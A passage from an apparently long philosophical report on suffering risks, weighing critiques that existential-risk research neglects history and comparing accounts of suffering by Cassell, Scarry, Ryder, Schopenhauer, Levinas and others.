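JSTOR also gives the opposite order, with 50% more results for human extinction than for genocide, which is odd for a humanities database. Half its results for "extinction" also came up under "human extinction", so the search probably counted any text containing both words, such as an article about humans hunting mammoths. Schuster and Woods themselves warn that psychologists use "extinction" for something unrelated, which inflates the Scopus figure. To find out whether a field neglects the history of suffering, one has to look at what its researchers cite.

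### People who have already lived through it

Schuster and Woods say there is no evidence that Bostrom, or anyone else in the field, has learned how Indigenous peoples have responded to genocide. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, who argues in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) that what many non-Indigenous people dread most about climate change has already happened to Indigenous peoples under colonialism. His examples include collapsing ecosystems, economic ruin, forced relocation and the break-up of cultures. He credits this insight to Candis Callison's work on Arctic peoples.

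Whyte applies the point to his own people. In the nineteenth century, many Potawatomi had to leave the Great Lakes for Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate, plants and animals were different. Losing access to a plant or animal can affect a community much as the species' extinction would, even if the species survives elsewhere. Whyte thinks his ancestors would have seen the present as dystopian science fiction, in which their descendants live with "dramatically curtailed collective agency". The phrase closely resembles Bostrom's wording about curtailed potential, but Whyte is describing something that has already happened.

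His article is about the climate crisis, and Schuster and Woods extend its reasoning to existential risk. That reasoning arguably applies even better to s-risks. Nobody can describe human extinction from experience, but the victims of an s-risk would live through it, perhaps for a very long time, and many people have already lived through prolonged, inescapable suffering on a smaller scale. Their accounts could help researchers judge how bad such lives are and what makes them better or worse.

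Writers on s-risks have often used fiction instead. Daniel opened his talk with an episode of *Black Mirror* about solitary confinement, although real prisoners have spent years in such confinement. Althaus and Gloor's paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk refers to Omelas, the city in an Ursula Le Guin story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. To explain an extreme s-risk, Knutsson asks readers to imagine a world of relentless torment whose innocent victims beg for death.

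Fiction is sometimes necessary, because nobody has ever been imprisoned as a digital copy that lives through months in a few seconds. But a thought experiment contains only what its author puts into it. A former prisoner might say that the worst part was something no author had considered, such as losing track of time or not being believed afterwards.

Whyte also describes a way of thinking about the future in which people imagine what their ancestors and descendants would advise them to do. Longtermists often treat future people as quantities in a calculation, whereas this exercise involves imagining their opinions. It can't show how likely an s-risk is, but it might change which risks people are willing to impose on others, because someone who imagines a descendant's objections has to answer them.

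### How far the charge applies to s-risk research

Neither the book's first chapter nor its third, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, mentions s-risks by name. Woods also qualified the charge in an interview on The Good Robot podcast, *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*. He said the book focuses on the field's early philosophical model, that the field is changing fast, and that many people in it now do policy-relevant work on future threats and human suffering.

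Several of the criticisms in the book don't apply to s-risk research. Schuster and Woods complain that nobody in existential risk studies seems to consider the extinction of animals or what it could teach us about our own. S-risk writers say little about animal extinction either, but the suffering of animals is central to their work. The book also cites the critic Claire Colebrook, who argues that Bostrom treats intelligence as what is worth saving. On her reading, the loss of intelligent life would count as extinction, while the destruction of a people would be "merely" genocide. S-risk researchers base moral concern on the capacity to suffer, which doesn't require much intelligence.

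The two sides have similar worries about utopia. Schuster and Woods worry that Bostrom's definition makes a glorious posthuman future compulsory, because never reaching one would count as an existential failure. Knutsson's related worry comes from his concern about suffering. He borrows the idea of "risks from philosophy" from the philosopher John Leslie, who listed ideas that could make extinction more likely. Knutsson suggests that a similar list for s-risks might include the belief that we have a cosmic purpose to settle the universe, or that adding happy lives is important even if it increases extreme suffering. He adds that nobody should silence an idea just because it is a risk factor.

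They also agree about consent. In The Good Robot interview, Schuster recalled a lecture about making volcanoes erupt on command to cool the planet. Many of the people living beside those volcanoes are Indigenous, he said, and the lecturer never mentioned asking them. Knutsson's objection to imposing risks on people who haven't consented would also apply to these residents.

The criticism of method fits s-risk research much better. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, Bostrom's lists and typologies give readers a quick overview, like a government briefing, but leave many of his assumptions unargued and separate disasters from their history. Introductions to s-risks often take this form too, dividing the risks into three types, giving brief examples of each, and then listing risk factors and interventions. They describe the victims as 10^25 unhappy beings or as units of suffering.

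Some abstraction is unavoidable when the victims don't exist yet, and comparing risks would be very hard without numbers. But Schuster and Woods also ask who benefits from a danger and who bears it. They point out that the minerals for advanced technology come largely from places where people have long been treated as expendable. Listing "advanced technology" or "conflict" as a risk factor leaves out who owns the technology or started the conflict. In the scenario where the use of digital workers leads to an s-risk, their owners find kindness too expensive, so researchers who study it have good reason to learn how earlier owners of plantations, mines and factories made similar decisions.

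The book's third chapter goes further, saying that reducing existential risk makes sense only when people confront concrete suffering, such as that caused by colonialism, racism and economic oppression. If that were right, reading more history wouldn't be enough to justify s-risk research, because most of the potential victims don't exist yet. But the chapter gives little argument for "only", and the claim is hard to reconcile with the authors' praise for work on preventing genocide, which also aims to protect people from things that haven't happened.

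Schuster and Woods aren't simply asking the field to pay more attention to suffering. They draw approvingly on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that people must not endanger humanity's continued existence but have no duty to end all suffering. On that point, Jonas is closer to people who work on extinction than to a strict negative utilitarian.

### What two papers cite

Reference lists offer a rough check on whether s-risk writers use history. The table covers the lists in Althaus and Gloor's 2016 paper and Knutsson's 2025 article. The categories and counts are this report's own.

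| | Althaus and Gloor | Knutsson |
|---|---|---|
| All works listed | 6 | 59 |
| Works of history | 0 | 1 |
| Works by or about victims | 0 | 1, arguably |
| Works on the philosophy of suffering | 0 | 5 |

Three of the six works that Althaus and Gloor list are about psychology, mainly why people are too optimistic or misjudge probabilities. The others are Bostrom's 2002 paper, Tomasik's essay on future suffering, and Yudkowsky's paper on human values and AI.

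The one work of history on Knutsson's list is Torres's 2023 book about the science and ethics of human extinction. It is a history of ideas about a disaster that hasn't happened, so it does little to answer the charge. The one work about victims is the psychiatric article on personal disasters, which a stricter count would leave out. The five works on the philosophy of suffering include a volume by the nineteenth-century pessimist Arthur Schopenhauer and an article about his view of pleasure. Counting works on harm, animal suffering and the ethics of creating new lives as well would raise the five to about a dozen. Of the 59 works, 21 are by Knutsson or other writers on s-risks, and another 14 are about risk and disasters in general.

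Two reference lists are too few to describe a field, and there are innocent explanations for the low numbers. The 2016 paper is a short essay, and Knutsson's article is about the ethics of risk, so it cites other philosophers. Without the same count for a related subject, such as climate ethics, it's unclear whether s-risk papers cite unusually little history. A reference list also leaves out books that influenced an author but didn't support a particular sentence.

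A fairer test is probably whether a paper that relies on history gives evidence for its claims. Althaus and Gloor do badly on this test because they cite no historical sources for theirs. They say that technology's record on people's treatment of animals is negative and that evolution produced vast amounts of misery. They also reject the million-to-one estimate of future happiness to suffering, partly "in the light of historical data" on both. The claims about animals and evolution are fairly easy to defend, but the data may not exist, because nobody has measured how much happiness or suffering there was in the past.

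DiGiovanni does better, but part of his history is second-hand. He supports his account of factory farming with figures on meat production, but he cites Althaus and Baumann on the cruelty of dictators rather than a historian or anyone who lived under a dictator. Sotala and Gloor come closer to real people's experience by citing the study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta. That study counted against their argument, which shows why such evidence is useful.

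### Criticism from inside existential risk studies

Some researchers on existential risk have made related criticisms of their own field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the field relies too heavily on what they called a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism (the hope of using technology to go beyond human limits), total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Few people hold all these views, and Cremer and Kemp objected to letting those few decide which disasters count. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from which futures are good, and to involve many more people in decisions about risk.

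Their concern about a small, unrepresentative group applies at least as strongly to s-risk research. Few people work in the field, and many of them give suffering more weight than most people would, though the field doesn't depend on total utilitarianism. Survivors of torture, slavery or long imprisonment are obvious people to consult about what counts as severe suffering. They might disagree with one another, and some might value survival more highly than the researchers do.

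Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2020), take their title from Bostrom's sentence and describe three waves in the history of existential risk studies. The first was openly transhumanist, and the second grew out of longtermism and effective altruism. The third draws on other fields, including disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. This history supports Woods's remark that the field is changing, so a criticism of Bostrom's early papers may not apply to current research.

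### Does the definition belittle past victims?

Bostrom's defenders can say that a definition based on scale isn't a judgement about the victims. A doctor who reserves the word "pandemic" for diseases that spread across many countries doesn't think local epidemics are unimportant. This is a good answer to the complaint that Bostrom's definition leaves out genocide, but it doesn't excuse the phrase "mere ripples", which isn't part of any definition and could have been left out without changing the argument.

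The early definition of an s-risk sets the bar too high for anything in history to qualify. But it does so by measuring against the total of past suffering, which includes every victim, whereas Bostrom's graph makes past suffering invisible.

That gives s-risk researchers a special reason to study history. They can't say whether an event passes the threshold without an estimate of how much suffering there has been. A rough estimate would often be enough, since a future with a million times as much suffering as the past would pass even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The accuracy of the estimate matters much more for smaller disasters, such as the suffering of one planet's wild animals.

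### Do unprecedented risks need other methods?

Another defence is that history provides little evidence about unprecedented events. DiGiovanni calls catastrophes on the scale of an s-risk unprecedented, and he is clearly right about the scale. Historians have no records of galactic civilisations from which to estimate how often they mistreat digital minds. Besides history, researchers therefore need scenarios, surveys and experiments on AI systems.

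Schuster and Woods, following Whyte, warn that calling a danger unprecedented can lead us to overlook people who have already suffered something similar. This is compatible with DiGiovanni's point, because an event can be new in scale even if its causes and the experience of it are old. Someone who calls the whole event unprecedented may never look for the parts that have happened before.

In The Good Robot interview, Woods says that people should plan for risks, read science fiction and talk about the future, as long as they also study the past. But he finds it "strangely ahistorical" to use an imaginary extinction to make real genocides and wars seem less significant. S-risk writers mostly use past cruelty and indifference to reason about what might happen later instead. But they could also make the mistake Woods describes if the enormous numbers in their scenarios led them to treat present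 suffering as negligible.

The book's third chapter also suggests, as a compromise, that political theories might do better with an arbitrary middle-length period, such as 100,000 years, than with goals that cover the whole future of life. That is about twenty times as long as people have kept written records, so it leaves room for most of the developments that worry s-risk researchers. But it would exclude some of the largest numbers, because settlers travelling below the speed of light couldn't reach other large galaxies in that time.

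### The historical work that exists

Researchers interested in the long-term future have also done more history than the critics imply. Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) traces how people came to realise, mostly since the Enlightenment, that humanity could die out. The studies of dictators, fanaticism and abolition discussed earlier also came from people concerned about s-risks or the treatment of sentient beings. Some of this work appeared before *Calamity Theory*, so if the charge covered people who work on suffering, it was too sweeping even in 2021.

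Most of these studies, however, are about why people commit atrocities, how campaigners stop them, or when thinkers first took extinction seriously. The people who endured the suffering appear much less often, and Whyte's article shows this gap most clearly.

The choice of cases can also affect the results. In the interview, podcast co-host Kerry Mackereth mentioned famines under the British Empire as an example of mass suffering that the field of existential risk studies overlooks. The 2026 study of fanaticism also left out the famines in British India, which made fanaticism look more dominant than it otherwise would have. A researcher who began with the victims of famine would probably have worried more about indifference and bad economic theories.

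The gap should be fairly easy to close. There are too few s-risk researchers to write their own history of suffering, but they don't need to, since the literature on genocide is already large. One or two of them could spend a few months reading it and find out whether it changes their list of risk factors.

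## Philosophical accounts of suffering and what they would change

Both definitions of an s-risk compare amounts of suffering. They assume that very different minds suffer in the same sense, that suffering comes in amounts, and that these amounts can be added across individuals. Doctors, literary scholars and philosophers have disputed all of these assumptions, mostly without considering the far future. Most of their views would only change which scenarios deserve the most worry, but Richard Ryder's would mean there are no totals for the definitions to compare.

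### A threat to the person

The American physician Eric Cassell thought that medicine had confused suffering with pain. In *The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine* (1982), he describes a 35-year-old sculptor whose breast cancer had spread. Her doctors were kind and competent, but she suffered from the treatment as well as the disease. She lost strength in the hand she sculpted with, the drugs changed her face and body, and each new hope exposed her to another disappointment. Her doctors could only have learned which parts of this she would describe as suffering by asking her.

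Cassell defines suffering as severe distress "associated with events that threaten the intactness of the person". A person in his sense includes a past, a family, social roles, a body and an expected future, and damage to any of them can cause suffering. He supports this with cases in which patients' suffering doesn't match their pain. Patients with kidney stones may writhe in pain and still say they aren't suffering, because they know what is causing it. One woman controlled her leg pain with a little codeine while she thought it was sciatica, but needed far more medication once she learned it came from cancer.

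Cassell adds that a situation causes suffering only if it affects how someone sees the future. Taken literally, this excludes many of the victims that s-risk researchers worry about. An insect, or a simple program with something like a pain system, may have no picture of the future and no sense of self to lose. By this definition, ten billion such programs could be in constant pain without suffering. Perversely, the definition also suggests that the owner of digital workers could end their suffering by deleting their ability to think ahead and leaving their pain unchanged.

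A defender of the s-risk concept can reply that Cassell was describing hospital patients and never claimed that other pain is unimportant. Someone who accepts his definition could say that s-risks concern severe pain as well as suffering. *What we mean when we talk about suffering*, a 2019 critique of Cassell, calls his model obscure and proposes two necessary conditions for suffering, a negative feeling and a loss of the sense of self. This account also excludes minds that have no self, so it doesn't make it easier to define s-risks by suffering alone.

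Cassell's point about meaning is harder to set aside. He argues again in *Diagnosing suffering* (1999) that two patients with the same symptoms will suffer differently, because each has different fears. Culbertson (2006), in *Eric J. Cassell's The Nature of Suffering and the Goals of Medicine*, draws the lesson that we will never know the suffering of others. If so, a researcher can't estimate how badly one victim suffers and multiply by 10^18. The multiplication would work best for digital minds, because exact copies in identical conditions should suffer identically, at least until their experiences diverge.

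His cases also help explain what would make some s-risks so terrible. Dying patients often suffered less once their doctors had shown they could control the pain, and some then tolerated the same pain without drugs. A mind in endless torment would have no such assurance, so measuring its pain alone might understate how badly off it was.

### Pain without words

In *The Body in Pain*, the literary scholar Elaine Scarry (1985) argues that physical pain resists language more than anything else does because it has no object. Most states of mind do have one, such as the thing a person fears or hungers for. Severe enough pain destroys language and leaves only cries. Nothing is more certain to the person who feels it, yet someone in the same room can doubt it or fail to notice it.

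Scarry argues that interrogation during torture mainly serves to take apart the prisoner's voice, and that the regime turns the prisoner's pain into a display of its own power. She describes the victim's world as shrinking and then disappearing. *On Evil, Pain, and Beauty* (Geddes and Scarry, 2000) returns to this idea in an interview, where Scarry says she means literally that pain and creation are opposites.

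This has political effects, because people give more attention to harms that are easy to describe. Scarry suggests that if threats to property were easier to put into words, it would be no surprise for a society to protect property long before it recognised the rights of disabled people. Her argument strengthens one of the main worries about s-risks, because victims who can't describe their pain would probably be the last to get help, and digital workers might have no way of describing theirs.

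Her account gives less support to measuring suffering in units. Doctors used to grade pain only as moderate or severe, which the psychologist Ronald Melzack thought was like describing what we see only by the amount of light. He and W. S. Torgerson sorted the words patients used into groups. "Flickering", "pulsing" and "throbbing" describe a rhythm, while "hot", "burning" and "searing" describe heat. The resulting McGill Pain Questionnaire can help a doctor decide whether to suspect arthritis, cancer or nerve damage. A calculation that assigns 50 units of suffering to one future and 1,000 to another again uses a single dimension, which Melzack found inadequate.

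Doctors need to know what kind of pain a patient has in order to treat it, whereas someone comparing disasters mainly needs to know how bad the suffering is. A patient with a burning pain in the arm and a cramping pain in the stomach can usually say which they would rather be rid of. Melzack's work also shows that outsiders can learn a lot about pain from what people say about it.

But that method depends on believing the speaker. Scarry points out that a patient's words are often the only outward sign of pain, since nothing shows up in a blood test or an X-ray. Animals can't describe their pain in words, while language models, which learn from human writing, could describe agony fluently without feeling anything. Scarry's advice to trust the voice was good for doctors, but it doesn't help us judge whether a machine is suffering.

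### Intensity and duration

Jamie Mayerfeld's account fits the s-risk concept much better. *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (Mayerfeld, 1999) defines suffering as feeling bad overall at a particular moment, and argues that people can measure it and compare it between individuals, though never easily. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, adopts this definition and stresses the word "overall". By this definition, someone with a sore knee at a joyful wedding is in pain but isn't suffering.

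On this account, a mind can suffer without having a self or a future, so insects and simple programs qualify if they can feel bad overall. But a program with one component that registers something unpleasant might not be suffering. The definition also complicates the idea of gross suffering, because good feelings have already offset some of the bad ones within each mind at each moment. The gross total still excludes happiness in other minds and at other times, and most s-risk arguments rely on that exclusion.

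Anyone who wants to calculate total suffering also has to combine intensity with duration. If the two are simply multiplied, ten hours at intensity 10 are as bad as one hour at intensity 100. If intensity is squared first, the single hour is ten times worse. Studies of human pain suggest that unpleasantness rises faster than people's ratings do near the top of the scale, but nobody knows by how much. Welfare Footprint, a project that measures the suffering of farm animals, records how long they spend in pain at each of four levels of intensity. It acknowledges that problems arise when someone has to weigh these levels against duration.

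The choice affects which s-risks look worst. Simple multiplication can make a vast population of mildly miserable workers worse than a small population in agony, while a scale that gives extra weight to intense suffering favours preventing the agony. For a digital mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain, an hour might feel like about six weeks, and felt duration seems the right measure.

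Mayerfeld's main moral claims don't depend on any of these totals. He argues that preventing suffering is more important than promoting happiness, and that the duty to relieve suffering is much stronger than most people think. Someone could accept both claims and still be unsure whether a particular event crosses the threshold for an s-risk.

### A thousand mild sufferers and one in agony

Richard Ryder, the British psychologist who coined "speciesism" in 1970, accepts that pain has a quantity but denies that the pains of separate individuals can be added together, because each pain must be felt by someone and nobody feels the sum. Ryder (2023), in *Speciesism and Painism*, calls this theory painism and uses "pain" for every negative experience, including boredom and guilt. He holds that the amount of pain within one individual is roughly its intensity multiplied by its duration, and that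 a given amount matters equally in a human, a dog or a robot that can feel.

He concludes that the number of victims in a disaster doesn't matter morally, and that its wrongness depends on the pain of the "Maximum Sufferer", the individual who is worst off. He objects to adding up feelings across individuals partly because it allows a group of sadists to torture someone if their combined pleasure is great enough. In *Painism Defended*, Ryder (2015) questions trading pain against pleasure as well as adding pains together.

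Suppose a thousand people each have a headache of intensity 2 for one hour, while one person endures torture of intensity 100 for ten hours. Multiplying intensity by hours gives 2 units of suffering for each headache, or 2,000 in total, and 1,000 for the torture. Someone who adds up suffering across people would therefore prevent the headaches and let the torture continue. Ryder would stop the torture, because he compares its 1,000 units with the 2 units that each headache sufferer endures. The table includes this case and two others.

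| Who could be spared | Plain sum | Sum with intensity squared | Ryder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with headaches, or one tortured person | The thousand (2,000 against 1,000) | The one (4,000 against 100,000) | The one |
| 100,000 people with headaches, or one tortured person | The many (200,000 against 1,000) | The many (400,000 against 100,000) | The one |
| 1,000 people tortured at intensity 99 for ten hours, or one at intensity 100 | The thousand | The thousand | The one |

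Most people would probably agree with Ryder about the first two rows and disagree with him about the third. That is a problem for his view, because the third row is the most like an s-risk, in which a great many victims would suffer severely.

If Ryder is right, a risk is not made worse just because more individuals would suffer, and both definitions of an s-risk fail because they compare totals that don't exist. Tormenting the single digital copy in Daniel's *Black Mirror* example would be as bad as tormenting a galaxy full of copies in the same way. Wildlife suffering on a thousand planets would be no worse than on Earth alone, unless some animal elsewhere suffered more than any animal on Earth. Deliberate torment of very long-lived minds would remain a special concern because duration still counts within a single life, and a mind in agony for a million years would be far worse off than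 any human has ever been.

Numbers can also matter indirectly on Ryder's view. Suppose each being has a one-in-a-million chance of a life of relentless torment. The chance that anyone has such a life is about 0.1% in a population of a thousand, but it is almost certain in a population of ten million. A larger population is therefore likely to have a worse-off Maximum Sufferer. This would support caution about filling space with new minds. Once such a life was almost certain to exist, however, adding more beings would make little difference unless they risked something even worse.

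Someone who thinks pain can be added up across individuals can turn Ryder's argument against his own method. Ryder multiplies the intensity of pain by its duration, but nobody feels ten hours of pain at once, just as nobody feels a thousand people's headaches. If that is why pains in different minds can't be added, it is hard to see why pains at different times can be. Ryder may have noticed the difficulty, since he refers to the duration of "recent" pain, but pain from an hour ago isn't being felt now either.

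Under his theory, connecting two brains might also one day let one individual feel another's experience directly. He adds together simultaneous pains within an individual, so joining a thousand people with headaches into one mind could create a Maximum Sufferer with 2,000 units of pain, twice as badly off as the torture victim. It seems strange that the connection would matter so much if every headache felt the same as before.

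Other philosophers share Ryder's concern for individuals but still take numbers into account. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, defends a form of partial aggregation and aims to "make the numbers count without directly counting the numbers". On such views, a large group's complaints can outweigh one person's if each is serious enough in comparison, so no number of headaches outweighs one person's torture, but a thousand cases of slightly milder torture do. Terrible suffering among vast numbers would still count as an s-risk. Mild suffering on an enormous scale would not, but hardly anyone had that in mind.

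In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding derives a similar preference for helping larger numbers from the virtue of compassion. He suggests that a compassionate person who could save either 10 or 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive would save the 1,000, even without knowing how the choice would affect all suffering everywhere.

Effective altruists have taken up the dispute too. *Is effective altruism fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, compares a case in which Bob suffers severe pain with one in which Amy and Susie each suffer the same pain. It claims that the second case contains more pain only if the women's pains together are a worse experience than Bob's. But someone can think the second case is worse without believing in a combined pain, because two people need help instead of one.

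### The pessimists

Some philosophers have asked whether a world that contains so much suffering is worth having. Mara van der Lugt's *Dark Matters* (2021) traces the argument from Pierre Bayle in the late seventeenth century to Arthur Schopenhauer in the nineteenth. She separates pessimism about the value of life from the expectation that things will get worse. S-risk researchers don't need the first view and need only a weak form of the second, since they can value life and expect the future to go well while worrying about a small chance of extreme suffering.

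In the dictionary he first published in 1697, Bayle made an argument close to the modern claim that the worst experiences are much more intense than the best. He compared health to a thin substance and illness to a dense one, so years of health may hold little good while a few days of illness hold a great deal of evil. But Bayle was writing about the problem of evil, which asks why a good God would allow suffering, and he had no programme for reducing suffering.

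Schopenhauer anticipated more of the field's arguments than any other writer of his period. In *The World as Will and Representation*, he describes living things as driven by a blind striving that he calls the will. He thinks satisfaction only ends a lack, and soon gives way to boredom or a new desire. He also denies that the happiness of thousands could make up for the agony of one person, which is roughly the conclusion Mogensen derived from two ordinary judgements. In a later essay, he invites anyone who thinks pleasure balances pain to compare the feelings of an animal eating another with those of the animal being eaten.

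Knutsson and Vinding take a related view of satisfaction, finding it plausible that nothing has positive value in itself and that a life can be flawed or flawless but no better than flawless. They picture empty space as peaceful and see no need to add anything to it. Schopenhauer similarly thought it would have been better if the Earth had remained as lifeless as the Moon. Knutsson and Vinding say their focus on suffering doesn't depend on their view of positive value, which is also not part of the definition of an s-risk.

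If Schopenhauer is right that suffering belongs to the nature of every living thing, almost any large future would contain an astronomical amount of it. "Risk" would then be too mild a word, and the concept of suffering risk would barely distinguish one large future from another. A defender of the concept can answer that even if all lives contain frustration, some futures consist mainly of boredom and disappointment and others of torture, and that securing the milder kind would be worth great effort. Schopenhauer had little faith in such efforts. He valued compassion but expected lasting release only from giving up the will.

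He also thought that the capacity for pain increases with intelligence and is greatest in geniuses. If that is true of machines, a superintelligence that caused an s-risk could also suffer the most from it. Animal researchers might reasonably doubt this rule, since a creature that can't understand its pain may also be unable to tell that it will end, which could make the pain worse.

Eduard von Hartmann's *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869) is even closer to the modern debate. Hartmann surveyed the pleasures and pains of health, love, work and so on, and judged that pain outweighs pleasure. He then described three illusions: that people can be happy in this life, that they will be happy after death, and that progress will make later generations happy. Sotala and Gloor also questioned a hope much like the third, that a rich and technically advanced civilisation would make its inhabitants'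 lives good.

Hartmann also argued that human extinction might solve nothing, because if people stopped having children, nature would eventually produce another creature like them and the misery would begin again. Negative utilitarians now give the same reason against trying to destroy humanity. Hartmann concluded that humanity should advance until it could end all willing, and the world with it, through a shared decision. Modern writers on s-risks differ from him most on this point. They want to prevent the worst futures by cooperating with people who hope for good ones, and most would regard his final act, if it were possible at all, as disastrous for cooperation.

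Hartmann's survey also shows the danger of drawing firm conclusions about the balance of pleasure and pain from impressions. His optimistic contemporaries looked at the same experiences and concluded the opposite, and nobody has since measured past pleasure and pain well enough to settle the question.

The Buddhist teaching on *dukkha* is much older. Translators usually render the word as "suffering", but it covers more than pain. The Buddha's first discourse counts birth, ageing, illness, death, separation from what one loves and not getting what one wants as *dukkha*. Later texts add that pleasant things are unsatisfactory because they don't last. In this teaching, craving sustains *dukkha*, and someone who ends craving can be free of it.

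Counting all suffering in this broad sense would work much like Schopenhauer's view, since nearly every conscious life would add to the total. The word "severe" in the early definition of an s-risk limits the concept to a narrower class of experiences. Buddhists also disagree with secular writers about death, since on the traditional view beings are reborn and extinction on one planet would not end their suffering. Traditional Buddhist texts describe countless worlds, and hells that last for immense ages, so the idea of suffering on a cosmic scale is much older than the space age. S-risk researchers differ in expecting technology and institutions to determine how much of it there will be.

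### Suffering that nothing justifies

The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas spent most of the Second World War as a prisoner in Germany while the Nazis and their collaborators murdered much of his family. In his essay *Useless Suffering* (1982), he argues that suffering has no purpose in itself. People have tried to give it one through theodicy, which explains why God permits evil, or through secular equivalents that treat present suffering as necessary for future progress. He thought such explanations were no longer believable after Auschwitz, the Gulag and Cambodia. He considered justifying another person's pain the source of all immorality, although people might still find meaning in suffering they accept for someone else's sake.

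An exchange rate between happiness and suffering can look like the kind of justification Levinas rejected. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding imagines a future with 10^32 people, of whom 99.999999% are extremely happy and the remaining 10^24 live in extreme suffering. Someone who calls this future good has to explain why it is right to create those lives of suffering. Vinding calls this challenge "the problem of evil 2.0" and applies it to people who choose to settle the universe, rather than to God.

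Levinas's view would support measuring s-risks by gross suffering, as both definitions do. It is harder to reconcile with weighing happiness against suffering to decide whether humanity's survival is worthwhile. People who do this can reply that comparing two outcomes doesn't justify the suffering in either, just as a doctor who treats the most badly injured patient first isn't claiming that the others deserve to wait. Levinas himself thought that justice requires comparisons when there is more than one other person to consider. But his essay gives no method for making them, so a policymaker who accepted his view would still need to find one.

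His objection also applies to some of the victims' allies. Lewis Gompertz, an early campaigner for animals, wrote in 1824 of a "general state of misery throughout the universe" (quoted by Vinding), but he thought the misery served a wise purpose and would end in time. That belief may help explain why he didn't foresee anything like factory farming.

### Social suffering

Anthropologists have objected to a different kind of abstraction, which treats suffering as something inside a single mind. In *Social Suffering* (1997), Arthur Kleinman, Veena Das and Margaret Lock use the term for what political, economic and institutional power does to people, and for how that power shapes responses to their troubles. In a famine, for example, policies may cause the hunger, and officials then decide who counts as needing relief. Families and communities as well as individuals suffer the illness or grief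 that follows.

This would change how researchers sort s-risks. If an s-risk is incidental to some other aim, Kleinman and his colleagues would want to know whose aim it was, who profited, and which rules let them ignore the harm. These questions suit the digital-worker scenario, where property law and competition between firms could matter as much as the design of the minds. They are also more useful to a reformer than a general warning about indifference, because people can change laws.

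The approach has less to offer on wild animals, whose suffering mostly predates any institution. It also makes totals harder to calculate. In the same book, Arthur and Joan Kleinman criticise the disability-adjusted life year, a unit that health economists use to compare diseases, for leaving out what an illness means to the people who live with it. The defence of such units is that a health ministry with a fixed budget has to compare diseases whether or not it uses numbers. S-risk researchers can make the same argument, provided they remember what their numbers omit.

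Scarry and the anthropologists disagree about how much culture matters. Scarry thinks the problem of expressing pain is universal and varies only slightly between cultures. Bueno-Gómez (2017), who discusses Cassell's work critically, treats persons as socially and culturally situated, and Kleinman, Das and Lock give social and cultural setting even more weight. On Scarry's view, researchers could learn something about unfamiliar minds from human pain in general, but if the anthropologists are right, findings from even well-studied human cases may not apply to another society, let alone a digital one.

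Kleinman and his colleagues also worry about who speaks for victims. The essay by the two Kleinmans discusses a Pulitzer Prize-winning photograph of a starving Sudanese child with a vulture nearby. The picture moved people to care, but it showed the child alone, without a family, a name or any sign of the war that had caused the hunger. Writers on s-risks face a milder version of this problem whenever they invent a tormented mind to make readers care, and the invented victim can't object to how it is portrayed.

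### Writers who do use the older philosophy

Some people who work on s-risks have read this literature, although the two reference lists examined earlier contain few historical or philosophical sources. Knutsson and Vinding's introduction to suffering-focused ethics draws on Buddhist ethics and quotes Shantideva's call to "dispel the pains of all". Vinding also points out that Shantideva, Gompertz and Moore touched on the suffering of wild animals, which newcomers often think is a recent and eccentric concern.

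Shantideva imagines someone who sees no reason to prevent another person's pain because they don't feel it. He replies that they don't feel their own future pain now either, yet they still protect themselves against it. Ryder's reasoning has the same weakness, since he adds up pain over time but refuses to add it across individuals. Shantideva goes on to argue that suffering has no real owner, so people should remove it simply because it is suffering. Someone who thinks the boundaries between persons matter morally will reject that step, and even if suffering has no owner, showing that pains can be added together would take a further argument.

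Knutsson has done similar work on more recent philosophers whom discussions of future populations can easily overlook, such as Hedenius. He and Vinding also cite a 1979 work by Ohlsson that contains a "Principle of Unacceptable Tradeoffs". It forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when this would mean someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. Knutsson's later view of risks imposed for a pure benefit is similar. Ohlsson's rule is stricter because it always takes precedence, whereas Knutsson thinks a good enough reason might justify the risk.

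Knutsson and Vinding also give weight to the victim's own judgement. If someone in agony says that nothing could make up for it, they think others should respect that. For animals and for people too distressed to judge, they consider it a serious moral problem that the victim hasn't accepted the suffering. Cassell similarly insisted that doctors ask patients about their suffering. Knutsson and Vinding's view also gives a philosophical reason to read accounts by survivors of prolonged torment. But survivors may judge differently once they are safe, and the principle doesn't settle whether their judgement during the agony or afterwards should count.

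Most of this work treats older writers as allies or as sources of lessons. In *The Significance of the Past*, Kahane argues that usefulness isn't the main reason to care about history. He imagines benevolent aliens who offer technology that would solve humanity's problems, on the condition that people close their museums and throw away their archives. The technology would be worth far more than any lesson from the past, but Kahane finds accepting it appalling. In his view, the people of the past mattered, and what they endured deserves a response even if it teaches us nothing.

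On this view, s-risk researchers would have a reason to learn about past victims even if doing so never changed their probability estimates. They could fairly answer that the duty doesn't fall on them in particular. Kahane is mainly concerned with reasons that people have collectively, and a society can act on those reasons through its historians while a few dozen researchers work on the future. That answer is less convincing when the researchers themselves make claims about how much suffering the past contained.
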